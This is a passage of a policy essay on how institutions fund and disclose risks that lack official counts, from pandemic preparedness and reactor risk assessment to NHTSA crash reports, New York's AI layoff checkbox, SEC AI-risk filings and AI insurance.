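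Economists also estimated expected losses, which served in place of a count. If a pandemic that costs $3 trillion has a 1 in 50 chance of starting each year, the expected loss is $60 billion a year. In 2016 an international commission convened by the US National Academy of Medicine estimated the same annual loss from pandemics, and recommended spending an extra $4.5 billion a year on prevention and preparedness. The economists Victoria Fan, Dean Jamison and Lawrence Summers included the value of lives lost and estimated about $500 billion a year. Even the lower estimate is about 13 times the cost of the commission's plan.

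Governments did not fund the plan before COVID-19. The expected loss of $60 billion a year is an average, and no finance minister sees it as an actual yearly loss. If the chance of a pandemic is 1 in 50 each year, a government with a four-year term has a 92 per cent chance of leaving office without one, and anything it spent on preparation will then look wasted. By contrast, even a poor fraud total or death toll describes something that happened to voters.

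### During and after COVID-19

COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, several hundred times as many as the September 11 attacks. Congress responded with about $4.6 trillion in relief, most of it to support households, businesses and state governments. Much of the health funding paid for vaccines, tests and treatment. Judging by the response to terrorism, a permanent increase in preparedness should have followed.

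In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years to develop vaccines, tests and protective equipment for future pandemics. In 2022 it raised the request to $88 billion over five years. Congress did not provide the money. It created a White House office for pandemic preparedness in December 2022, and six months later, in a deal to raise the government's debt limit, it took back more than $25 billion of unspent COVID-19 funds.

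International funding followed a similar course. The WHO and the World Bank estimated that poorer countries needed an extra $10.5 billion a year in outside finance to prepare for pandemics. The Pandemic Fund, which opened at the World Bank in 2022 to supply some of it, had raised about $2 billion in total by mid-2024.

The second Trump administration then cut further. In March 2025 the health department moved to cancel about $11 billion in pandemic-era grants to states and other bodies, though courts blocked some of the cancellations. In August it ended 22 projects worth almost $500 million on mRNA vaccines, the technology behind the fastest-developed COVID-19 vaccines. The US withdrawal from the WHO took effect in January 2026.

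Despite its daily official death count, COVID-19 therefore did less for long-term preparedness budgets than the September 11 attacks did for counterterrorism budgets. Several differences could explain this. Spending after the 2001 attacks went to agencies with permanent staff, and a new department then defended their budgets each year. Pandemic preparedness stayed split among several parts of the health department and was funded mainly through emergency laws, which expire. Arguments over lockdowns and vaccines also made the subject partisan. A single comparison cannot separate these causes, but preparedness spending had already surged and declined after swine flu and Ebola, which were much less divisive. Institutional weakness therefore probably mattered more than the quarrels over COVID-19.

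Britain's experience suggests that ranking a risk highly does not guarantee funding to prepare for it. The public inquiry into COVID-19 concluded in July 2024 that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans assumed influenza. It also found that the government had let some of that work lapse while staff prepared for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union.

### Calculating an accident that has not happened

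In the early 1970s, nuclear engineers could not use accident records to estimate how often a reactor core would melt, because reactors were too new. But pumps, valves and diesel generators had failed many times in power stations and other industries, and those failures had been recorded. Probabilistic risk assessment uses such records to calculate the chance of an accident from the chances of the smaller failures that would have to happen first.

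A reactor core stays hot after shutdown and must be cooled, which takes electricity. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant has two backup generators.

1. The plant loses power from the grid. This happens once in ten years, so the probability is 0.1 a year.
2. Both backup generators fail to start. Each fails once in 20 attempts, so the chance that both do is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025.
3. The operators fail to restore power or improvise cooling in time. The probability is 0.2.

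The chance of the whole chain is

0.1 × 0.0025 × 0.2 = 0.00005 a year, or once in 20,000 years

A full assessment repeats this calculation for thousands of chains and adds up the results. A third generator with the same failure rate would cut the probability of this chain by a factor of 20, and the plant's owner can compare that reduction with the price of the generator. The owner could not make that comparison from a count of past meltdowns or a list of worst cases.

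The weak point is the multiplication in the second step, which is valid only if the two generators fail independently. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel or a flood, the chance of losing both rises from 0.0025 to about 0.007, and the accident becomes nearly three times as likely. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut the grid connection and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators. Errors also compound along the chain, as they could in Detica's formula for stolen intellectual property, and the estimate leaves out any chain of failures that nobody has thought of.

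### The Reactor Safety Study

The Reactor Safety Study was the first full assessment of this kind. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed it for the US government, and the final version appeared in October 1975. His team analysed two reactors in detail and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The executive summary compared the danger with more familiar ones, estimating that 1,000 people were about as likely to be killed by an accident at any of 100 reactors as by a meteorite.

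The American Physical Society, reviewing the study in draft, found that it greatly understated deaths from cancer in the years after an accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigned for stricter reactor safety, criticised its treatment of failures with a common cause. In 1978 a review group appointed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found the stated margins of error far too narrow. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It also thought the executive summary a poor guide to the full study, much as Detica's headline was stronger than its own cautions justified. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and declared the overall risk estimate unreliable.

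Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread their instruments and turned down the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. By then, American commercial reactors had run for about 400 to 500 reactor-years. If the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 had been right, the chance of a melt by that date would have been about 2 per cent. The accident was some evidence against the estimate, though one accident can't prove it wrong.

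The Three Mile Island accident nevertheless raised the standing of probabilistic assessment. Regulators had concentrated on a sudden break in the largest pipe, but the Reactor Safety Study had found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the danger. Three Mile Island combined all three. The two main investigations recommended wider use of the method. In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked every plant to search systematically for its weak points, and in 1995 it adopted a policy of using the method across its work. People had first valued the study for its estimate of total risk, which turned out to be its least reliable part. Its ranking of dangers remained useful because comparing two chains of events within one plant requires much less accuracy than estimating the risk of the whole industry.

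Regulators required investment in safety before both the study and the accident. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, companies already needed a licence, which the government could refuse to a plant that did not adequately protect the public. After Three Mile Island, which caused no known deaths, the commission ordered better training, control rooms and emergency plans, and the industry set up its own inspection body within the year. Plant owners paid for most of this, and since 1990 they have also paid nearly all of the commission's costs through fees. Reactor safety therefore does not need a new federal budget allocation each time public attention returns.

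### What took the place of a count

| Risk | What moved decision-makers to act | What happened to the money |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | One event, then a powerful department | Rose steeply and stayed high for a decade with very few deaths |
| Pandemics | Outbreaks; expert models and official warnings had little effect alone | Rose with each outbreak and fell afterwards |
| Reactor accidents | A legal duty, which an expert model and one accident later refined | Became a continuing cost for plant owners |

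Pandemics were the most neglected of the three risks between outbreaks, although their losses had been calculated most carefully. These cases therefore contradict the simple claim that governments neglect what they cannot count. Model results seem to have led to action only when someone had the power to require it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could order a plant to fix a weak point, while the pandemic economists could only publish their results.

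The substitutes for a count also differ in how well they direct money. An event shows that a disaster is possible, but it draws spending towards preventing a repeat of that event. A department has an incentive to protect its budget whether or not the danger persists. A legal duty can lead to excessive precautions, because the regulator that demands them rarely pays for them. AI loss of control also has no official count, so the practical question is who could act on an estimate if one existed. However, all three cases come mainly from the United States and concern risks that became famous. Dangers with no count, event or regulator leave few records of the decisions that nobody made.

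## Two compulsory forms: driver-assistance crashes and AI layoffs

Governments can also count harms by requiring companies to fill in a form, and two US authorities have done this for AI. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, has required companies to report crashes involving self-driving and driver-assistance systems since 2021. New York State has asked employers about automation in its mass-layoff notices since March 2025. NHTSA expects about 9,000 new crash reports a year. New York employers had filed about 750 notices by early 2026, and none listed automation as a cause.

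### When a company must report a crash

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers two technologies. Driver assistance, which engineers call Level 2, controls steering and speed while the driver watches the road. Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known example. Automated driving systems, such as those in Waymo's driverless taxis, do all the driving within set conditions. A company must report a crash if its result was serious enough and either system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash.

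| Result of the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag going off, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | Report within five days |
| Property damage only | No report | Monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car did the hitting |

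The order requires 106 named companies to report allegations as well as confirmed crashes. Under the definition in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a customer's claim, a lawsuit or a news story is enough, even if the company hasn't verified it. The company doesn't have to decide whether its system caused the crash.

NHTSA relaxed the order in April 2025, with effect from 16 June. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* notes earlier speculation that the second Trump administration would repeal it. Companies now have five days to report the worst crashes, where some reports used to be due within one. They no longer report driver-assistance crashes whose only serious result was a towed car, or most minor bumps in which another vehicle hit a stationary driverless one. They can skip months with nothing to report, and usually only one company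 reports each crash. NHTSA estimates that the paperwork fell from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

The changes also mean that report counts from before and after June 2025 aren't directly comparable. A drop after that date could come entirely from the new rules, much as the pregnancy checkbox raised recorded maternal deaths.

The order was due to expire in April 2026. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* reported in October 2025 that a proposal for a permanent rule would follow within weeks, but in May 2026 NHTSA was still planning one. Meanwhile it asked the White House budget office for permission to collect the reports for another three years.

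### Thousands of reports and no mileage

NHTSA expects 3,704 new reports a year about driver assistance, which it says is consistent with the number it is receiving under the new rules. It expects another 5,425 about automated driving, including 2,615 about minor crashes that companies report monthly.

Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, counted 1,493 separate crashes with automated driving engaged in the four years to June 2025, or about 370 a year. The new estimate is nearly 15 times that annual figure. Growth in driverless taxi fleets presumably explains much of the difference, but the estimate is also a planning figure used to budget for paperwork, and Wiacek's count excludes duplicate reports.

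These totals cannot show whether the cars are becoming safer, because companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. Many of the records are also unsuitable for comparing driverless cars with human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, told NHTSA that it had discarded 25 per cent of the records it examined for such a comparison, because the crash was not on a public road, a person was driving, or there had been no crash at all (IIHS, 2026). It then discarded 78 per cent of the remaining crashes as less severe than those people normally report to the police, which left about 165 of every 1,000 records.

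IIHS asked NHTSA to collect monthly mileage for each location. NHTSA declined, saying the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. The agency can still demand a company's mileage once it opens an investigation.

Mileage data would make crash counts much more informative for driverless taxis, whose operators record nearly everything. It would help less with driver assistance, because makers differ in how many of their cars' crashes they learn about. Some cars notify their maker when an airbag goes off. Other makers learn of a crash only if a customer complains and mentions that the system was on. The table compares two hypothetical makers.

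| | Maker with good data links | Maker that relies on customers |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system on | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Crashes that meet the criteria | 100 | 150 |
| Share of those the maker hears about | 90% | 20% |
| Reports to NHTSA | 90 | 30 |
| Reported crashes per billion miles | 90 | 30 |

A driver-assistance system can be 50 per cent more dangerous per mile than a rival and still appear three times as safe in reported crashes. When NHTSA first published figures, in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes. Tesla had many cars on the road and good data links, and NHTSA warned that companies with such links report more fully and quickly. Tesla's 70 per cent share therefore could not show whether Autopilot was worse than its rivals. Even Tesla's records have gaps. NHTSA found in 2024 that the company mostly learned of crashes in which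 airbags or similar devices had gone off, and airbags go off in only 18 per cent of the crashes that police record.

### From reports to recalls

NHTSA has acted on individual reports, much as FBI staff used individual complaints to warn victims of cryptocurrency fraud. Only part of the evidence for the largest recall came from reports made under the order. NHTSA opened its investigation of Autopilot in August 2021, about six weeks after issuing the order, because of 11 crashes since 2018 at scenes where emergency vehicles had stopped. It received further cases during the investigation and eventually examined 956 crashes. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. By April 2024, NHTSA had opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked.

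The reports led directly to an investigation that NHTSA opened in October 2024. Four of them described Teslas crashing in fog, glare or dust while using Full Self-Driving, the company's more advanced driver-assistance system. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. A year later NHTSA opened another investigation, into Teslas that ran red lights, citing six crash reports and complaints from owners.

The agency also depends on companies to describe crashes honestly. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise told NHTSA about the collision but left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and Cruise later paid a federal penalty of $1.5 million for its incomplete reports.

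NHTSA states that driver-assistance reports have "informed numerous NHTSA investigations", but it does not say how many would have gone ahead without them. Even with these reports coming in, the agency lost about 4 per cent of its workforce in government-wide dismissals in February 2025, including people from the small office that oversees vehicle automation.

### Judging a phase instead of a rate

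When nobody can calculate a rate, a rougher judgement might still help a regulator decide where to send investigators. Abraham and colleagues propose sorting AI incidents into six phases, modelled on those of an epidemic: no evidence yet, rare, expanding rapidly, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. A rare type of incident would need only monitoring, while a rapidly expanding one would need investigators at once.

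They tested the idea on driverless cars, using California's compulsory collision reports, rather than the federal ones, as the standard. Software assigned a phase to each month, once from the news-based AI Incident Database and once from the state's reports. The two sets of phases matched in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.062, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

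Abraham and colleagues then argue that a panel of experts could do better with the same news reports, but they did not convene one, so their only evidence is their own reasoning. They set aside incidents involving Teslas, because a person was supervising the car, and read the rest for signs that companies had started or stopped driving somewhere. They found three turning points: Waymo's first collision in February 2016, Cruise's expansion in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after the accident of October 2023. The last two came six and two months, respectively, after the nearest shifts in the state's data.

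The researchers had already analysed the state's data, so this was hardly a blind test. They also assumed that a company's cars do not become more dangerous while it keeps driving in the same places, which is what a regulator would want to check. They acknowledge that the exercise identified changes in how much companies were driving, not changes in risk.

The researchers had no compulsory reports of deepfakes to check their results against. After adjusting for media attention and for the popularity of eight deepfake tools among programmers, their software detected a lasting rise in incidents from March 2022. They link the rise to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both came out in 2023, a mismatch that independent experts would probably have noticed.

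### The box that nobody ticked

An employer in New York with at least 50 staff has to give the state 90 days' notice of a mass layoff, which usually means cutting 250 full-time jobs, or as few as 25 if they make up a third of the site (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*). Governor Kathy Hochul announced in January 2025 that the notice form would ask about AI. Until then, information on how many workers AI was replacing was largely anecdote and speculation, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY*. The form now has a box for "technological innovation or automation", and an employer that ticks it has to name the technology.

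After 11 months, 162 employers had filed 750 notices covering nearly 28,300 workers, and none had ticked the box, according to Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York*. In December 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) still reported none.

The best-known count of AI layoffs, by contrast, comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a private firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It adds up the job cuts that US employers announce each month and sorts them by the reason given. The totals below come from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, and the AI figures come from Giella.

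| January to November | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All announced job cuts | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
| Cuts attributed to AI | 54,694 | 142,393 |
| AI share | 4.7% | 20.6% |

At the 2025 share of 4.7 per cent, New York's employers would have attributed about 1,300 of the 28,300 job losses in their notices to AI.

The AI share of job cuts rose both because AI-attributed cuts grew by 160 per cent and because all other cuts fell by half. If other cuts had stayed at their 2025 level, the AI share in 2026 would have been about 11 per cent.

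Monthly figures fluctuate even more. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That month Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, announced that it would use automation to cut 20 to 30 per cent of its product-supply staff by 2030. Between November 2025 and November 2026, announced cuts rose from 2,304 to 16,807 among consumer goods companies and from 1,380 to 15,790 in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based. This one company's four-year plan probably accounts for most of both increases and may account for much of the AI total.

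### What economists find

Official employment figures do not separate out job losses attributed to AI. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports a small net loss of jobs and a fall in unemployment to 4 per cent. The government's survey of job turnover recorded about 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals in a typical month of 2025. Challenger's AI-attributed cuts averaged about 13,000 a month in 2026, less than 1 per cent of that total.

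Instead of asking employers why they cut jobs, economists can compare jobs that AI can do with jobs it cannot. Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues used American payroll records in 2025 and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones. The Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption across the whole labour market that October, and a Danish study found almost no effect on pay or hours. These results can all be right, since losses among young programmers and customer service staff would hardly show in a national average. All three studies predate most of the cuts in Challenger's 2026 total.

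The Stanford result points to a weakness in both the form and Challenger's count. A company that stops recruiting graduates has nothing to announce, so neither records the change.

### Why employers give different answers

A company gains nothing by blaming layoffs on AI on an official form, and Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) quotes a warning of "real reputational risk" in doing so. The question is also hard to answer honestly, because companies can take decades to reorganise around a new technology and the state has not explained what counts. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, said that until there is clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

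The same company has different incentives when it addresses investors, who are generally optimistic about AI. A cut that follows weak sales or too much hiring sounds better to them if the company describes it as a move to automation. In October, Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) pointed out that labour data did not support employers' frequent references to AI. New York's zero could therefore be too low and Challenger's 142,393 too high.

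Companies face less pressure when they answer a confidential survey. In 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked businesses in its region about AI, and about 1 per cent of service companies reported laying off workers because of it in the previous six months. That suggests the true number in New York was low at the time, though not zero.

### Facts and reasons

The two forms differ most in what the company has to decide. A carmaker has to state whether a driver-assistance system was on in the 30 seconds before a crash. The car's computer has often recorded this, and NHTSA can check the carmaker's answer against police reports, news stories and owners' complaints. The 30-second rule includes some crashes that the system did not cause, but it leaves the company little to interpret.

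An employer has to state why it cut jobs, which means judging whether those people would still have been employed without the technology. No machine records that, and nobody outside the company has the evidence to contradict its answer. Both forms use the same attribution filter, but New York has the employer apply it, even though the employer has the most to lose from the answer.

The state's layoff form could instead require employers to list the tasks the laid-off workers did and any software the company had introduced in the past two years to do them. This would overstate AI's role, as the 30-second rule overstates that of driving systems, but officials could check the answers and apply the same test to every employer.

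California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law in September 2026 that will require employers, from July 2027, to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff. According to the bill's digest on CalMatters, they will also have to name the job functions they will automate. The state will publish quarterly totals. A California Assembly committee recommended covering cuts that AI causes "in whole or in substantial part", so that employers could not avoid disclosure by naming a second reason. Employers still decide whether AI was the cause, and Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the penalties have not changed.

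Connecticut has also required employers since October to disclose in their layoff notices whether the cuts are connected to AI. In June 2026 New York's legislature passed a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring (Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). In late August its sponsors were still urging Governor Hochul to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

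The main federal proposal is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in November 2025. It would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. Two Democrats and a Republican introduced a House version in June 2026. Neither chamber had passed the bill by early December. Unless the department checks the answers, a national form would probably produce the same result as New York's, on a larger scale.

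### Is zero worse than nothing?

New York's zero contains very little information, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose a share p of the 162 employers cut jobs because of AI, and a share r of those would admit it. The chance that nobody ticks the box is

(1 − p × r)^162

The table gives the largest value of p that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of no ticks at all.

| Share of such employers who would tick the box | Largest share of employers that could have cut jobs because of AI |
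|---|---|
| All | 1.8% |
| Half | 3.7% |
| One in ten | 18% |
| One in twenty | 37% |

The same answers on the form could mean that AI rarely caused mass layoffs in New York or that employers rarely disclosed it. If only one in twenty employers was frank, AI could have played a part in more than a third of the mass layoffs.

A zero is also harder to correct than an undercount. Analysts can multiply the FBI's fraud losses by seven or by 25, and debate which is right, but multiplying a zero leaves it at zero. In a budget formula like Gordon and Loeb's, a recorded loss of zero always produces a budget of zero. An official with no figure, by contrast, has to look for other evidence and may find the payroll studies.

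That did not happen in New York, where politicians plainly did not believe the state's count of zero. The legislature passed its annual reporting bill four months after the press reported that nobody had ticked the box. When Hawley argued for the federal bill, he cited forecasts of 10 to 20 per cent unemployment but no counts. Legislators could compare the state's figure with Challenger's monthly one, and they had constituents who said they had lost their jobs to AI. So far, though, they have mostly responded by asking for more reports, which commits very little money to workers who lose their jobs.

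A zero like this would do more damage where there is no other figure to compare it with and the people affected do not know that AI was involved, as with a lender's biased scoring model. People usually drop caveats when they repeat a figure, so "no cases reported" can easily become "no cases". New York could test its own figure cheaply by having a university ask the same 162 employers the same question in confidence, and publishing both sets of answers together.

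## What companies tell investors about AI risk

An employer that leaves New York's automation box blank risks very little, but a company that misleads its shareholders can be sued or fined. Companies with shares listed in the United States must describe their material risks in annual reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. These reports give some idea of which AI risks companies treat as serious, even when there is no official figure for them.

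The SEC has declined to write special disclosure rules for AI and relies on its general ones. Investors cannot sue under the main US anti-fraud rule over a company's silence alone, though the SEC can still act. But a company may mislead investors if it describes a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had done this with the misuse of its users' data.

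Under this test, a harm to other people matters only if it could cost the company money. The European Union's sustainability reporting rules use a wider test, double materiality, which also covers a company's effects on people and the environment, even if they cost it nothing. The rules cover ten topics, including climate change and workers, but none is specifically about AI.

The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk in their public filings rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in 2025, according to *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) by The Conference Board, a research organisation whose members are mostly companies. Its later report, *Disclosure of AI Risks Surges from 12% to 83%* (2026), puts the share at 83 per cent as of December 2025. Fortune (2025) points out that the organisation defines AI broadly enough to include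 robotics and automation, so some of the warnings concern older technology.

Damage to reputation was the most common warning in 2025, made by 38 per cent of companies, followed by cybersecurity at 20 per cent. No official statistic measures how much AI damages companies' reputations, so a published figure cannot explain why that risk came first. National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) calls the drafting of these passages "inherently defensive", and a company's lawyers can add another warning with almost no effort.

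### Matching incidents to filings

*Whose Risks Count?*, a November 2026 study by Simeon Allmendinger and three colleagues, tested whether companies' warnings cover the harms that AI has caused. The researchers combined the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and a third public collection into a set of 9,001 incidents since 2016. They also gathered 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved.

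Three quarters of the incidents dropped out because they involved no company that files with the SEC. This excluded private companies, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, Google's parent. The researchers then kept only cases with a filing both before and after the incident, which left 1,901.

They then sorted incidents and filings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, security weaknesses and false information. An incident counted as disclosed if a company involved had named that type of risk in its filings. For example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024. The previous annual report from Alphabet, Google's owner, had warned of "harmful content", so the incident counted as disclosed. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60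 to 80 per cent. This incident did not count as disclosed because Alphabet's filings never mentioned harm to the supply of reliable information.

| | Company named the risk type before the incident | Company had not named it |
|---|---|---|
| Named in the next filing | 845 | 99 |
| Not named in the next filing | 7 | 950 |

For half of the incidents, the company's filings named that type of incident neither before nor after it happened. Filings named the type for 67 per cent of the 796 system failures, in which an AI system made errors, broke down or came under attack. They did so for only 2 per cent of the 169 harms to society at large, which include disinformation, damage to the news media and concentration of power.

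A company that names many types of risk will match some incidents by chance. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. By chance alone, filings would have named 54 per cent of system failures and 29 per cent of harms to society in advance. They actually named 62 per cent and 1 per cent. The gap also appears within single companies. Microsoft, for example, had named 60 per cent of its system failures in advance and none of its harms to society.

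The 2 per cent figure is less robust because it depends on how finely the researchers divided the risks. They repeated the match with seven broad groups, and then counted any mention of harm from AI.

| How closely the filing had to match | All incidents with no match | System failures with no match | Harms to society with no match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type, out of 24 | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| Same group, out of 7 | 42% | 33% | 58% |
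| Any harm from AI | 26% | 20% | 33% |

When risks are sorted into seven groups, a warning that a chatbot may give wrong answers counts as a warning about damage to public information. The researchers reasonably prefer the finer division, but the 2 per cent figure depends on that choice and rises to 42 per cent with a looser match.

### Checking the AI coders

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did most of the sorting. A human coder independently labelled 100 incidents and 100 filing passages and agreed very closely with the model (Cohen's kappa of 0.92 for incidents and 0.89 for passages). A smaller Anthropic model recoded a tenth of the incidents and agreed closely on the type of risk (0.88 to 0.90), but less closely on which organisation had used the system (0.66 to 0.84).

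The researchers also used Opus and a third model, Claude Fable 5.1, to check whether matched passages described the harm that had occurred. Each model found that they did in 89 of 94 sampled cases. All three models come from one company and may make the same mistakes, so the 200 human labels are stronger evidence. Almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI, so a stricter test would have found fewer disclosed incidents.

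### Warnings that arrived together

The share of incidents without a matching warning fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026, but it barely fell for harms to society.

| Kind of harm | Share with no matching warning, earlier | Share with no matching warning, recently |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
| Discriminatory or demeaning treatment of groups | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
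| Harms to society at large | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

Companies seldom began warning investors about a type of AI risk after an incident of their own. Of the 972 occasions on which a company first named a type of risk, only 6 per cent followed an incident of that type at the same company in the previous year. Ninety-four per cent came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, and more than a quarter came in the first three months of 2024, during the annual reporting season. Companies seem to have responded more to general excitement about AI and to other companies' legal warnings than to any record of harm.

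Incidents rarely changed the wording of these warnings either. Of the 1,901 incidents, companies themselves reported 33, and only 23 led a company to revise its warning to mention the particular technology, product or harm. In December 2018 a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon's annual reports before and after the accident mentioned no harm from AI. Such an accident may be too small to matter to investors in a company of Amazon's size.

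The study inherits the press bias of the incident databases. A more important limit for understanding budgets is that a company can warn about a risk in a filing and do nothing about it, or spend heavily on a risk it never mentions. Research on cybersecurity found that companies' warnings were associated with later breaches, but the link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to include such warnings regardless of their exposure.

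Disclosure can still change behaviour when companies report facts about their own record. According to earlier research cited in the study, injuries at American mines fell after owners had to include safety records in financial reports. Investors could compare those specific results, whereas the AI passages mostly list things that might go wrong.

### What executives and boards report

Surveys avoid some of the defensive drafting found in company filings. The Conference Board asked 130 executives, largely from US public companies, which AI risks mattered most to their company, and published the results in April 2026. Cybersecurity and data breaches came first (58 per cent), followed by privacy (33 per cent), problems putting AI to work (28 per cent) and legal liability (27 per cent). Reputation, the most common warning in filings, was not among the top four.

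Three quarters of the same executives expected AI to disrupt employment on a large scale within three years. Yet the Society for Corporate Governance's *AI Governance from Principles to Practices* (2026) reports that companies ranked workforce and environmental risks far below cybersecurity. The two surveys may overlap, since both found that 23 per cent of respondents rated their boards highly on AI knowledge. Executives can evidently expect a large harm to society without ranking it among the main risks to their own company.

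Oversight by boards is growing from a low base:

- Morrison (2026), in *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations*, describes a review by ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote. It covered more than 3,000 US companies, of which 245, about 8 per cent, disclosed any board-level oversight of AI.
- Among the 100 largest US companies by revenue, nearly half cited AI risk as part of the board's oversight by October 2025, triple the 2024 level, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Board Oversight of AI Triples Since ’24* (2025).
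- Cybersecurity Dive reports a 2025 survey by PwC in which 35 per cent of boards had formally built AI into their oversight. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* gives another measure in its title. Both firms sell advice on governance, so they gain when boards feel behind.

Plans to invest in better oversight are modest. In the Conference Board's survey, 26 per cent of executives expected their company to give the board more AI education, and 21 per cent planned to add directors with AI or technology expertise. Filings show that 2.7 per cent of S&P 500 directors had AI expertise in 2025, while 27 per cent had cybersecurity expertise.

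Those results cover who oversees AI and what worries them, but not what figures directors see. Companies probably hold more data on cybersecurity than on any other AI risk, because their own systems log attempted break-ins. Break-ins also harm the company directly. Cybersecurity's top ranking could therefore reflect boards responding to the available data or, equally well, to their company's own losses.

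### Insurance without a loss record

Insurers need figures more than boards do, because they set prices by estimating how often claims will occur and how much they will cost, normally from past claims. For AI, those records hardly exist. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) examined policies that explicitly cover AI and found that none had a published loss development triangle, the standard table of how the cost of each year's claims grows as they settle. Two of the specialist sellers had offered such cover for less than two years. The reinsurer Munich Re has offered it for longer but does not publish the detailed losses.

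*Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that in March 2026 more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from "silent" cover, meaning older policies that neither include nor exclude AI. Insurers collect no premium for that risk and cannot easily see how large it is. The paper's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and maintains a safety standard for AI agents, and so has a commercial interest in a larger market.

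Many insurers are now excluding AI risk. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, filed clauses that allow them to leave generative AI out of general liability policies from January 2026. State regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of such exclusion forms. Other insurers sell AI cover, but the largest standalone policies pay at most $50 million, a tenth or a hundredth of what the biggest users would need.

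An insurer can exclude a risk or cap its cover without knowing how large the risk is, so these are natural responses when no figure is available. Exclusions and caps can also affect investment outside insurance. After the September 2001 attacks, insurers abruptly withdrew terrorism cover, and major construction projects stopped until the government intervened.

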